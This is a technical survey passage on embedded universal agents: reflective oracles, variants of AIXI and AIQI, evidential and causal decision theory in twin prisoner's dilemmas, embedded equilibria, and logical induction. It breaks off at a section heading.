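The phrase "grain of truth" comes from game theory. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who start with beliefs about each other's strategies and learn as they play. This raised the problem of finding a reasonably large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, describe a small example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy in the class cooperates until a fixed time or until either player defects, whichever comes first, and then defects permanently. A player who expects the opponent to defect at step 50 does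 best to defect at step 49, which is also a strategy in the class. The class therefore contains its own best responses, but it covers only a narrow range of behaviour in one known game. The class of all strategies, by contrast, is too large for any prior to give every member a positive weight.

### Joint AIXI

The most direct remedy is to use the universal prior to predict the agent's actions as well as its percepts. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this fails. Wyeth and Hutter examine such an agent, which they call joint AIXI, in their paper on embeddedness failures.

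AIXI's hypotheses take its actions as given. Joint AIXI instead applies Solomonoff's prior to the whole sequence of alternating actions and percepts, and predicts each percept from everything before it, including the latest action. Suppose two equally weighted hypotheses give the cleaning robot a 0.9 and a 0.1 probability of sealing a leaking drum. When the robot seals the drum, joint AIXI changes the weights to 0.9 and 0.1 before it sees any result. AIXI's weights would stay equal until the next percept. Joint AIXI can therefore learn about the world from its own behaviour, which is reasonable if the same laws produce both.

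Joint AIXI's actions come from a calculation that none of its hypotheses can carry out, so it has no grain of truth about the sequence as a whole. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions.

In about the simplest environment possible, there are two actions, 0 and 1, and the reward is a copy of the last action. AIXI learns this easily, because the copying environment is one of its hypotheses and its total loss is limited. But for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never converges on the rule. The probability it assigns to the correct reward falls short of 1 by at least some fixed margin infinitely often, and the probability it assigns to the whole series of rewards goes to zero.

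The result adapts an older one about prediction. In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) studied sequences in which every second bit repeats the bit before it and the other bits can be anything. They remark that any child would quickly learn this pattern, but prove that Solomonoff's prior can fail to learn it. Whether a predictor can learn the predictable part of its data when the rest is unpredictable also matters for ordinary machine learning, because a program that labels images should be able to learn the labels without being able to predict the images. Kusum (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that the free bits in the proof are chosen using the predictor's own probabilities, and the resulting sequence is uncomputable.

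Rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1 solves the problem for deterministic rules. Lattimore and colleagues' proof also shows that the problem comes from the missing probability, since the probability of the wrong bit goes to zero with or without rescaling. A program that reproduces the sequence so far and then breaks the copying rule also describes a string with a definite end, because anyone who knows the rule can see where the program breaks it. As the string gets longer, the combined weight of such descriptions becomes negligible compared with that of all programs whose output begins with the string.

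The remaining shortfall must be missing probability. For example, the predictor might give 0.7 to the right bit, 0.001 to the wrong one and 0.299 to neither. Rescaling the two bits' probabilities to sum to 1 raises the right bit's to about 0.999. If joint AIXI treated missing probability as death, it would assign a probability of about 0.3 to dying, even though the pattern is easy to predict.

Wyeth and Hutter conclude that the rescaled joint prior learns every deterministic environment, whatever actions are taken. They think the result is unlikely to extend to environments with randomness, though the question is open. They also have no guarantee of fast learning like the one for AIXI's own prior.

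The failure proves that joint AIXI lacks the usual guarantee, but not that it is a bad agent. Nobody knows how it would behave. It chooses its own actions and might never produce one of the harmful sequences. Those sequences are uncomputable, but that doesn't rule them out, because joint AIXI's actions aren't known to be computable. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that the joint prior sometimes predicts better than AIXI's prior because it also learns from actions.

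### Reflective oracles

In the world that always contradicts the agent, a machine could find out exactly which bit the agent thought more likely. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano avoided this problem with the reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that sometimes answers at random.

The oracle answers queries from machines that can toss coins. Each query specifies a machine, an input and a threshold $p$. The oracle answers yes if the specified machine outputs 1 on that input with probability above $p$, and no if the probability is below $p$. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may randomise its answer in any proportion. The specified machine may use the same oracle, and may even be the machine making the query.

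A machine could query whether its probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2 and then do the opposite, outputting 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no.

- If the oracle always answers yes, the machine always outputs 0. The probability of a 1 is then 0, so the answer should have been no.
- If the oracle always answers no, the machine always outputs 1, so the answer should have been yes.
- If the oracle tosses a fair coin, the machine outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 1/2. At that value the oracle may randomise, so its behaviour is consistent.

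The coin toss is the only solution. With a threshold of 0.7, the oracle would have to answer yes 30 per cent of the time, and the machine would output 1 with probability 0.7.

The oracle also handles machines that may run forever. Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.3 and otherwise never stops. The oracle has to answer every question about it as if the probability of a 1 were some fixed number between 0.5 and 0.7. This divides the remaining 0.2 between the two outputs, so every machine with access to the oracle defines a complete set of predictions.

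An agent that uses the oracle can have a grain of truth even about the world that contradicts it. Give that world a weight of $2^{-20}$ again. The agent loses more than one bit whenever its probability for a 1 differs from 1/2, so this can happen at most 20 times on average. At every other step the probability is exactly 1/2, so the oracle may answer at random, which makes the world's behavior random too.

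### Reflective AIXI

Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor used the oracle to build a version of AIXI whose hypotheses are all the environments a machine with the oracle can compute. The important step is showing that the agent is itself such a machine.

The agent finds the output probability of any machine, without running it, by repeatedly asking whether the probability is above or below the middle of the remaining range. Each question halves the range, so 20 questions narrow it to about a millionth. The agent can then average over its hypotheses and calculate the value of each action to any accuracy, since discounting makes the distant future negligible.

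It still has to choose between actions whose values may be exactly equal, which is one of the obstacles to computing AIXI. Let $V(\alpha)$ and $V(\beta)$ be the values of two actions. The agent describes a machine that outputs 1 with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[V(\alpha) - V(\beta) + 1\big]$$

and asks the oracle whether this is above 1/2. If the values are 0.6 and 0.5, the probability is 0.55 and the oracle answers yes, so the agent takes $\alpha$. If they are equal, the oracle may answer either way, and either action is optimal.

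Reflective AIXI is no harder to compute than its hypotheses. Those hypotheses include worlds that contain a second reflective AIXI, so the learning problem is realizable.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano first proved that reflective oracles exist, but their proof did not show how to approximate one. In 2016 Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved that some reflective oracles are limit computable, so an ordinary program with access to random bits can approximate reflective AIXI ever more closely. Wyeth and Hutter point out that this result is better than any proved about the exact version of AIXI, and think researchers may have underrated the approach.

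Kusum shows that the oracle also fixes the failure of joint prediction. In the copying environment, one hypothesis uses the predictor's own probabilities for the actions and gives probability 1 to each reward copying the last action. The predictor's forecasts are too hard to compute for this hypothesis to belong to Solomonoff's class, but it does belong to the reflective class. If its weight is 1/1000, the predictor can lose at most about 10 bits more than the hypothesis does. Both give the actions the same probabilities, so the whole difference comes from the rewards. The predictor can therefore give the correct reward a probability of 1/2 or less at most nine times, even if an adversary picks the actions. Kusum also proves that the predictor learns random rules. Whether the ordinary predictor does so is still an open question.

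### Players that learn about each other

Wyeth and colleagues use the oracle to solve Kalai and Lehrer's problem for a very broad class of strategies. The class contains every strategy that a machine with the oracle can compute, including all the computable ones. It also contains a mixture that covers every member, and a best response to beliefs based on that mixture. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein had presented a solution in 2016, but Wyeth and colleagues write that it was incomplete for Kalai and Lehrer's original version of the problem.

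In the original version, the players repeat a known game forever. Wyeth and colleagues prove that Bayesian players with these beliefs come to play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal odds. Players who care mostly about the current round end up close to this, although a Bayesian player never expects to gain by randomising.

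Earlier theorems had suggested that this was impossible. John Nachbar proved that no class of strategies can meet four plausible conditions at once. One of them, purity, requires roughly that every random strategy could by chance produce the same actions as some deterministic strategy in the class. The reflective class violates purity. If all the machines are put in a numbered list, a strategy can consult the oracle at each step $t$ to contradict machine number $t$. Every deterministic strategy is somewhere on the list, so this strategy is certain to differ from each of them at some step.

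Dean Foster and Peyton Young gave a different argument. Rational players randomise only between actions of exactly equal value, and an arbitrarily small random change to the rewards would almost certainly break any such tie. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, so it doesn't allow arbitrary real numbers as rewards. The oracle also fills in a probability for machines that don't halt, which affects the players' beliefs and can make two values exactly equal. This answers the theorem, but the random behaviour then depends on the oracle to create exact ties.

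Bayesian players who don't know the game may stop exploring too early, as AIXI does. Wyeth and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling, which explores more. In every computable game, the probability that each player's strategy is within $\varepsilon$ of a best response to the others then approaches 1. The strategies are limit computable, and the players need not know at the start that other players exist.

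The least plausible assumption is that all agents use the same oracle. Many reflective oracles exist, and they can give different answers where the rules don't determine one. Wyeth and colleagues find the assumption hard to justify for people, although they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. It is much more natural for one agent modelling itself.

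### Agents that predict their own choices

Reflective AIXI knows how it will choose in future, because it plans its later actions along with the present one. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent called Self-AIXI that has to learn its own policy from experience. It keeps a mixture $\xi$ of environments, as AIXI does, and a mixture $\zeta$ of policies that might be its own. After a history $h$ it takes the action

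$$a = \arg\max_{a'} Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h, a').$$

Here $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h, a')$ is the expected discounted reward if the agent takes action $a'$ now and afterwards acts as $\zeta$ predicts, in the environment that $\xi$ predicts. This formula maximizes only over the present action, whereas AIXI's also maximizes over future actions. The idea comes from game-playing programs such as MuZero, which search for good moves and train a network to predict what the search will choose, so that they need less search later. In small experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI outperformed an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two.

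Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's. One of the two assumptions the proof needs is that Self-AIXI's policy belongs to the class of policies it mixes over. They gave no interesting class with this property, but Wyeth and colleagues later supplied one using reflective oracles.

The other assumption, which Catt and colleagues call being "sensible off-policy", concerns actions the agent doesn't normally take. It requires, roughly, that the agent fall only slightly further short of the best possible value after the least favourable action than after the action it does take. With a discount factor of 0.95, the first shortfall must be less than about 1.05 times the second. Catt and colleagues conjecture that this holds except in exotic cases.

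Wyeth, who calls the condition "reasonable off-policy", objects that it comes close to assuming the conclusion. He uses a colleague's example of an agent that wants to get from one island to another. The agent swims very well, but after jumping in it could also choose to sink. Suppose staying is worth 0.5, arriving 1 and drowning 0. If the agent thinks there is only a 30 per cent chance that it will swim once it is in the water, it values jumping at 0.3, so it stays. It would in fact choose to swim, but it never finds this out because it never jumps. The condition assumes that the agent already knows it would swim, without the experience of having jumped.

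AIXI would jump because it assumes it will carry out its plan. It keeps returning to the radioactive room for the same reason, even though it doesn't carry out its plan there. An agent that is uncertain about its own future actions can learn to avoid the room, but it may also never learn to swim. Wyeth suspects that a trade-off like this is unavoidable, and the example supports his view.

### Self-reflective AIXI and self-trust

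Wyeth's design, self-reflective AIXI, combines joint AIXI with a reflective oracle. It uses one prior for the whole sequence of actions and percepts, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward given that action and the history. Because the agent is itself a machine with access to the oracle, it has a grain of truth about its own behaviour.

Self-AIXI starts with separate beliefs about itself and its environment, whereas self-reflective AIXI doesn't. Wyeth argues that this difference hardly matters with a reflective oracle. Each agent's prior assigns any history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other's does, so the difference works like an initial bias that evidence can remove. Either agent can therefore learn whether its actions and its environment have a common cause.

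Self-reflective AIXI also avoids the division by zero in the problem of the five-dollar and ten-dollar bills, because its prior gives every finite history a positive probability. Wyeth leaves open what happens when the agent learns so much about itself that it assigns an extremely small probability to taking the five. Its estimate of the five's value would then depend on hypotheses that it otherwise considers almost impossible.

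He also tried to prove that an agent that trusts itself behaves almost optimally in a deterministic environment. The theorem was supposed to show that if self-reflective AIXI is almost certain that its history comes from its own policy acting in the true environment, its value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. The reasoning is that an agent that makes the best choice now, and expects to keep doing so, is in effect planning its whole future.

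Wyeth has since marked this theorem as broken. The proof assumes that the agent's estimates are accurate for every action, but the agent can underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take. Suppose the swimmer is 99 per cent sure of the hypothesis that describes its actual policy of staying on the island. To evaluate jumping, it has to suppose that it jumps, which that hypothesis rules out. Its estimate then comes entirely from the other 1 per cent of its beliefs, which may predict that it will sink. If they do, it stays on the island, as the favoured hypothesis predicted. Wyeth thinks a special kind of reflective oracle might allow a repair, but he doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

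### A universal agent without a world model

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, avoid this problem by making their agent, AIQI, explore. AIQI is model-free, which means it learns how good its actions are without building a model of the environment. Most practical reinforcement learning works this way, but all earlier universal agents with proofs of optimality used a model.

AIQI predicts its own return, the discounted reward over the next $H$ steps, for each action it could take. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted return, and with a small probability $\tau$ it picks one at random. It learns from the returns that followed its earlier actions. The return from a given step isn't known until $H$ steps of reward have come in, so AIQI inserts past returns into its record only at every $N$th step, where $N$ is at least $H$. It uses $N$ predictors in rotation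 so that it has a prediction at every step.

The theorem applies to any class of environments for which the predictors have a grain of truth, meaning that they give positive weight to the true probabilities of AIQI's returns. Those probabilities depend on how AIQI uses the predictors. A reflective oracle can again satisfy this condition. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, with suitable settings, AIQI's value then eventually stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best attainable from its current situation, with probability 1.

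For a discount factor of 0.95 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, Kim and Lee's conditions give these settings:

| Setting | Required value |
|---|---|
| Chance $\tau$ of a random action | At most 0.0005 |
| Levels used to record a return | At least 2,000 |
| Steps $H$ in each return | 149 |
| Steps $N$ between recorded returns | At least 226 |

On the island, an AIQI with two actions would jump at random about once in 4,000 steps. These jumps provide the experience that Self-AIXI lacks. Kim and Lee use the same method to repair the result about Self-AIXI, so that it no longer needs the off-policy assumption. If Self-AIXI also takes occasional random actions, its value eventually comes within a small margin of the best possible value, and the margin depends on how often it explores.

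Under this repair, the random actions never stop, so if one of the two actions is always fatal, an agent with these settings has only about an 8 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 steps. The agent is still optimal under the theorem, because asymptotic optimality does not penalise mistakes that cannot be undone. The proof is also far from guaranteeing quick learning. It has to cover plans of up to 77 steps that the agent might follow only by chance, and for two actions its guarantee applies only once a measure of the predictors' error falls below $10^{-281}$.

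AIQI can also fail to learn from a history that another policy generated. It learns how well each action turns out when that policy continues, which may be a poor guide to what AIQI could achieve itself. Kim and Lee construct a case in which some policy learns to act optimally from such a history and AIQI doesn't. Hutter's theorem about self-optimising policies implies that AIXI would succeed there.

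### Computation without limits

All of these agents have unlimited computation. Even a limit-computable agent may need an astronomically long time before it makes good choices, and it can't tell when it has reached that point. Wyeth and Hutter call this the main serious limitation of reflective AIXI. An agent that already computes instantly gains nothing from faster code, and they say it is unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself.

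Wyeth no longer expects the theory of AIXI to deal directly with limited computation. An agent with AIXI's powers would have no use for a calculator or a scrap of paper, so we can't learn from its choices when a real agent should use them. He thinks approximations of AIXI may be more informative.

He also admits that a theory of unlimited embedded agents could be a "theory of nothing". Any agent inside a universe with limited computation has limited computation too. A theorist can imagine both the agent and its world gaining more and more computing power, but the result may depend on which grows faster.

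## Optimal choice when other agents reason alike

An agent can learn to predict a world containing agents that reason as it does and still not know what to do there. AIXI treats its action only as an input to the environment. But if another agent runs the same program, the action is also evidence about what that agent will do. Taking this evidence into account can change which action is best, and more computing power doesn't settle whether the agent should do so.

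### The Twin Prisoner's Dilemma

An AI system plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. It has conclusive proof that the opponent runs the same decision procedure, and it cares only about its own reward:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 1 |

In causal decision theory, an agent judges an action by what the action would cause. It treats its choice as an independent intervention, so the choice doesn't change its beliefs about anything it can't affect. Let $p$ be the probability that the copy cooperates. Cooperating is worth $2p$, and defecting is worth $3p + (1-p) = 1 + 2p$. Defecting is better by 1 whatever $p$ is, so two causal agents defect and get 1 each.

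In evidential decision theory, an agent judges an action by what it would expect if it learned that it had taken that action. If the copy makes the same choice with probability $q$, the expected payoff is $2q$ for cooperating and $q + 3(1-q) = 3 - 2q$ for defecting.

| Probability $q$ of the same choice | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
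| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

An evidential agent therefore cooperates with a perfect copy, and with an imperfect one if $q$ is above 3/4. More generally, with these payoffs it cooperates if doing so raises the probability of the other's cooperation by more than 1/2.

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, show that the two rules differ in a single term. Let $s$ be a hidden state, meaning facts that the agent can't see and that may influence both its action $a$ and its next percept $e$. The probability of the percept is

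$$\sum_s P(e \mid s,a)\,P(s \mid a) \quad\text{(evidential)}, \qquad \sum_s P(e \mid s,a)\,P(s) \quad\text{(causal)}.$$

### Cases against each theory

Newcomb's problem has the same structure. A predictor puts a million dollars in an opaque box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. A transparent box holds $1,000. An evidential agent takes only the opaque box, provided the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time. A causal agent takes both, because the predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty. If a causal agent can sign a contract before the prediction, though, it will pay $300,000 for one that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes, whereas an evidential agent takes only the opaque box without such a contract.

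Evidential reasoning fails in a different case. Suppose a harmful parasite makes people fond of cats, and an agent can pet a kitten. Petting it is worth 1, and having the parasite is worth $-10$. The chance of having the parasite is 0.3 for people who pet kittens and 0.1 for those who don't. An evidential agent values petting at $1 - 3 = -2$ and refraining at $-1$, so it refrains. But petting doesn't cause the parasite, so refraining loses the agent 1 without making it less likely to have the parasite.

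An evidential agent can also avoid free information. If it could look into Newcomb's opaque box before choosing, it would take both boxes whatever it saw, so it expects to find the box empty if it looks and therefore prefers not to look.

Everitt and colleagues judge a theory by how much utility its followers get. By that standard, causal agents do worse in Newcomb's problem and evidential agents do worse in the kitten problem, so they conclude that neither theory is the final answer.

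### Agents with beliefs about whole universes

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* builds a theory of learning agents on the evidential rule. Its hypotheses are universes. A universe $\lambda$ gives a probability to every history, including the agent's own actions, so it describes the agent and its environment together. When the agent considers an action $a$ after a history $h$, it first updates the weight of each universe as if it had already taken the action:

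$$w(\lambda \mid ha) = w(\lambda \mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a \mid h)}{\rho(a \mid h)},$$

where $\rho$ is the weighted average of all the universes. It then predicts the next percept with the new weights. The policy with the highest expected reward under these predictions is an embedded best response. Joint AIXI follows a rule of this kind, as Wyeth and Hutter point out. Self-AIXI doesn't, because it keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment.

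Meulemans and colleagues choose the evidential rule because it opens up new ways to cooperate and because it fits current foundation models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow for causal interventions. The second reason makes the rule convenient but doesn't show that it is rational.

Their main example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two identical agents that don't know they are identical. Each cares only about the current round, so neither cooperates in the hope of a later reward. Each starts with a probability $\alpha$ that the opponent is a copy. Otherwise, it assumes that the opponent's strategy is an independent draw from the same distribution as its own. Let $m_k$ be the probability that a randomly drawn strategy defects in each of the first $k$ rounds against an opponent that does the same. After $k$ rounds of mutual defection, the probability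 that the opponent is a copy is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,m_k}.$$

Cooperating raises the probability of the opponent's cooperation by exactly this amount, so the agent switches to cooperation once it exceeds 1/2. Suppose $\alpha = 0.1$ and $m_k$ halves with each of the first four rounds:

| Rounds of mutual defection | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a copy | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.64 |

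Both agents start cooperating in the fifth round. They never stop, because each further matching choice can only strengthen the evidence that they are copies.

With a different prior, the same agents defect forever. If a fifth of the strategies defect forever against a defector, $m_k$ can't fall below 0.2, and the probability that the other agent is a copy never rises above 0.36. In general, the agents eventually cooperate if $\alpha$ exceeds $m_\infty/(1+m_\infty)$, where $m_\infty$ is the share of strategies that defect forever against a defector.

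### Functional similarity and simplicity

An agent's choice can be evidence about others even when they aren't exact copies. Two AI systems may come from the same base model, or two agents may independently arrive at similar solutions to the same problem. Meulemans and colleagues measure this functional similarity by the information that the agent's policy $\pi$ and its environment $\nu$ share. For a universe made up of the two, it is

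$$S = \log_2 \frac{w(\pi,\nu)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)},$$

where $w(\pi,\nu)$ is the prior weight of the universe, and $w(\pi)$ and $w(\nu)$ are the total weights of all universes with that policy and with that environment.

Suppose an agent thinks that it and its opponent are each equally likely to be a cooperator or a defector. If it is sure that they are copies, the universe with two cooperators has a weight of 1/2, while $w(\pi)\,w(\nu)$ is only 1/4, so the similarity is 1 bit. If it thinks the two are independent, the similarity is 0. At the break-even point of $q = 3/4$, the similarity averaged over all the universes is about 0.19 bits, so a little shared information can be enough to change the best action. The measure doesn't distinguish matching actions from opposite ones. An opponent that is certain to do the opposite also shares 1 bit with the agent, but the best response to it is to defect,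 for a payoff of 3.

A simplicity prior favours universes with similar agents because these universes have shorter descriptions. Two unrelated agents whose programs take 1,000 bits each need about 2,000 bits, while two copies of one such agent need about 1,000 bits plus a short instruction to run the program twice. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, for every reference machine, Solomonoff's prior connects an agent's beliefs about itself with its beliefs about its environment, and that functional similarity has no upper limit. The proof uses a long subroutine shared by the policy and the environment, which counts once in the description of the universe but twice in separate descriptions of its parts.

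They also suggest, less convincingly, that simplicity supports a large $\alpha$ in the repeated game. A pair of copies outweighs any particular pair of different agents, but there are far more of the latter. If the instruction to run a program twice takes 10 bits, copies get roughly a thousandth of the total weight. Always defecting is one of the simplest strategies, and if it alone gets more weight than copies do, the two agents never cooperate. The outcome again depends on the reference machine, unless the agents have other evidence that they are copies.

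### Subjective and common equilibria

The definition of a Nash equilibrium assumes that if one agent changed its policy, the others would keep theirs. Mutual cooperation in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma is therefore not a Nash equilibrium, since either player could raise its payoff to 3 by defecting alone.

Meulemans and colleagues define two alternatives. Policies and beliefs form a subjective embedded equilibrium if they meet two conditions:

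- Each agent's policy is an embedded best response to its own beliefs about the universe.
- Each agent's beliefs give the right probabilities to the histories that the agents' policies produce.

Mutual cooperation meets both conditions if each twin believes that the other will do whatever it does. An agent that is certain to cooperate still needs a value for defecting, and calculating one directly would mean dividing by zero, as in Emmy's choice between the two bills. The definition avoids this by taking a limit. Suppose the agent gives mutual defection a small probability $\varepsilon$ and mutual cooperation the rest. For every positive $\varepsilon$, defecting implies that the twin defects too, so defecting is worth 1, and it keeps that value as $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero. The result depends on the choice of limit. If $\varepsilon$ is instead the probability that the agent defects while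 its twin cooperates, the agent still cooperates with certainty in the limit, but defecting is worth 3 and cooperation is no longer a best response.

An embedded equilibrium removes this freedom. All the agents know each other's policies and share a probability distribution over possible universes. Which universes are possible depends on how the agents are related, for example through common genes or because a designer chose to make an AI play against itself. The agents use the true probabilities for actions they might take, and use the shared distribution to work out what would follow from actions they would never take.

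| Equilibrium | What an agent assumes if it deviates | Can twins cooperate? |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | The others' policies stay the same | No |
| Subjective embedded | Whatever its own beliefs imply | Yes |
| Embedded | Whatever the shared distribution implies | Yes, if the distribution links their choices |

Every Nash equilibrium is an embedded equilibrium for a shared distribution that holds the other policies fixed, so the new definition allows mutual defection too. Every embedded equilibrium is a subjective equilibrium, but some subjective equilibria are not embedded.

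The convergence theorem applies to infinitely repeated games in which the agents see each other's actions and know their own payoffs. Each agent's prior must have a grain of truth about the actual universe, including the agent's own policy, and must give every possible history a positive probability. Then for any $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a time after which, with probability above $1-\varepsilon$, the agents play an $\varepsilon$-subjective embedded equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each agent's policy is an exact best response to its beliefs, which are within $\varepsilon$ of the truth about how play will continue. If the agents start with the same prior, their play also comes close to an approximate embedded equilibrium. Reflective oracles can supply the grain of truth.

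### Mistaken beliefs about actions never taken

A subjective equilibrium requires an agent's beliefs to be right only about what actually happens, so the agent can be optimal according to its own beliefs while being wrong about every action it avoids. This matters little for ordinary agents in repeated games with known payoffs, because Kalai and Lehrer proved that each of their subjective equilibria leads to the same play as some Nash equilibrium. The corresponding result fails for embedded agents, because some subjective embedded equilibria lead to play that no embedded equilibrium produces.

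When the agents also have to learn their rewards, the definition excludes almost no policies. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, for every environment and every set of deterministic policies, some beliefs make those policies a subjective embedded equilibrium. For example, an agent beside the playground slide may believe that it climbs only in universes where the slide is broken. It then rests forever, earning a reward of 1/16 per step, and never sees anything that contradicts this belief. An agent with a dogmatic prior has to believe that disobedience leads to hell, while an embedded agent can also treat the thought of disobeying as evidence that it is already in hell.

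In this wider setting, a dualistic agent can also learn to cooperate with its twin. One of its hypotheses may be that the environment copies its action. If that hypothesis has a weight above the same threshold as before, the agent comes to believe that its cooperation causes the opponent's. This belief is false, but the agent never observes anything in play that contradicts it. Part of the case for the embedded agent is therefore that it cooperates for a better reason, since "my opponent is like me" is a more natural hypothesis than "my opponent copies whatever I do".

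The same weakness affects agents that plan only a fixed number of steps ahead and rely on a model of themselves for later steps. Meulemans and colleagues construct a case in which such an agent has a grain of truth but never converges to a best response to its own beliefs. The result applies to Self-AIXI and disproves the conjecture that its off-policy assumption fails only in exotic cases.

### The causal objection

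A causal decision theorist would say that this reasoning confuses evidence with influence. The agent's choice doesn't causally affect the twin's, and whatever the twin does, the agent gets 1 less by cooperating than by defecting. Many philosophers find this convincing. In a 2009 survey that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4 per cent favoured taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and 21.3 per cent favoured taking one.

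Meulemans and colleagues accept the causal rule for an agent outside the system it models, because its action interferes with the system and the usual correlations may no longer hold. But an embedded agent's deliberation is part of the universe, so nothing intervenes from outside. If the agent still treats its choice as an intervention, it ignores evidence about similar agents, predicts them less accurately and receives a payoff of 1 instead of 2.

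This reply is strong for exact copies, because two runs of the same deterministic program on the same input must give the same output. It is weaker for the kitten problem, because the correlation between petting and the parasite comes from people who act on impulse and may not hold for an agent that calculates. An embedded agent could learn this by petting kittens, but it will never pet one if its prior makes petting look bad enough, and the convergence theorem doesn't require its beliefs about petting to be right.

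Functional decision theory is a third option, in which an agent asks what would happen if its decision procedure gave a different output everywhere it runs. Nobody has a satisfactory mathematical account of what it means for a deterministic program to output something it doesn't. Meulemans and colleagues get similar cooperation from an agent's ordinary uncertainty about which policy it is running. A commenter in a forum discussion of their paper described the result as a rigorous, embedded form of evidential decision theory. Their agent still updates on what it sees before it chooses, so, like an evidential agent, it is reluctant to look into Newcomb's box.

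### Parts of embedding that the theory leaves out

*Embedded Agency* describes four problems. The embedded equilibria address the problem of choice, and the grain of truth addresses part of the problem of world-models. Meulemans and colleagues leave open how an agent could safely modify its own decision procedure or goals while staying faithful to its earlier goals.

Their universal agents are also incomputable. A practical approximation would probably lack a grain of truth, and nobody knows whether its predictions would then get slightly worse or fail badly. Like other agents that rely on reflective oracles, these agents must all use the same oracle. Separately built systems that meet for the first time would not share one, and the theory doesn't yet explain how they could come to predict one another.

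## Guarantees when no hypothesis describes the whole world

A household robot can predict fairly well how a cup will slide across a table, but it can't predict everything the people in the house will do. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) points out that any class of hypotheses containing an exact description of the physical world would be intractably large, because the world is computationally far more complex than the agent. Every hypothesis the robot can use is therefore incomplete or false, and theorems that assume a grain of truth don't apply to it.

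When none of an agent's hypotheses describes the whole world, an optimality criterion can't require the agent to learn the truth about everything. One approach concerns the agent's beliefs about calculations it hasn't finished. Others allow hypotheses that describe only part of the world.

### A market in mathematical statements

An agent can know exactly how a program works and still not know its output, because it hasn't had time to run it. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this kind of ignorance. If the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that it is, because any statement implies a true one. The laws of probability then require the agent to be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses this example to explain why a reasoner with limited time needs a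 different standard.

Their standard is based on a market. Every mathematical statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the agent posts a price for every share, and these prices are its probabilities. A slow deductive process publishes theorems. On day $n$ it might publish every theorem with a proof of at most $n$ characters. Traders buy and sell at the posted prices. A trader is efficient if the time it takes to compute its strategy for day $n$ grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

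Suppose the price of a share in "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $4.50 by then, and every share it owns or buys later brings a guaranteed profit of 50 cents. Its profits can grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded, which Garrabrant and colleagues call exploiting the market. They define a logical inductor as a market that no efficient trader can exploit.

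The definition of logical induction weakens the old argument that anyone who breaks the laws of probability will accept a combination of bets that is sure to lose. A bookmaker can find such a combination by knowing a theorem that the agent doesn't. Logical induction protects the agent only against bookmakers with limited computing time.

The digits of π illustrate what this protection achieves. Suppose the $n$th statement is that a particular digit of π is a 7, and the positions of these digits grow so quickly that nobody can compute the digit for statement $n$ by day $n$. If new statements always cost 20 cents, a trader can sell a share, wait for the deductive process to settle it, and then sell another. It receives 20 cents each time and pays out $1 about one time in ten, so it gains 10 cents per share on average. If the price were always 5 cents, the trader could profit by buying instead.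 The price of the $n$th statement on day $n$ must therefore approach 10 cents. Once the deductive process reaches a digit, the price of that statement moves to 0 or $1.

This result assumes that no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's own prices, can pick out a subsequence in which 7s are more or less common than usual. If such a rule exists, a trader can use it, so the prices have to reflect the pattern.

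Logical inductors also learn patterns that are slow to prove. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. Checking successive inputs takes 1 day, 10 days, 100 days and so on, while the statement "the output for input $n$ is 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down for every $n$. A logical inductor's price for the $n$th statement on day $n$ approaches one dollar, even though the check finishes long after day $n$. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results after verifying enough of them.

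### Why the market exists and why it may be slow

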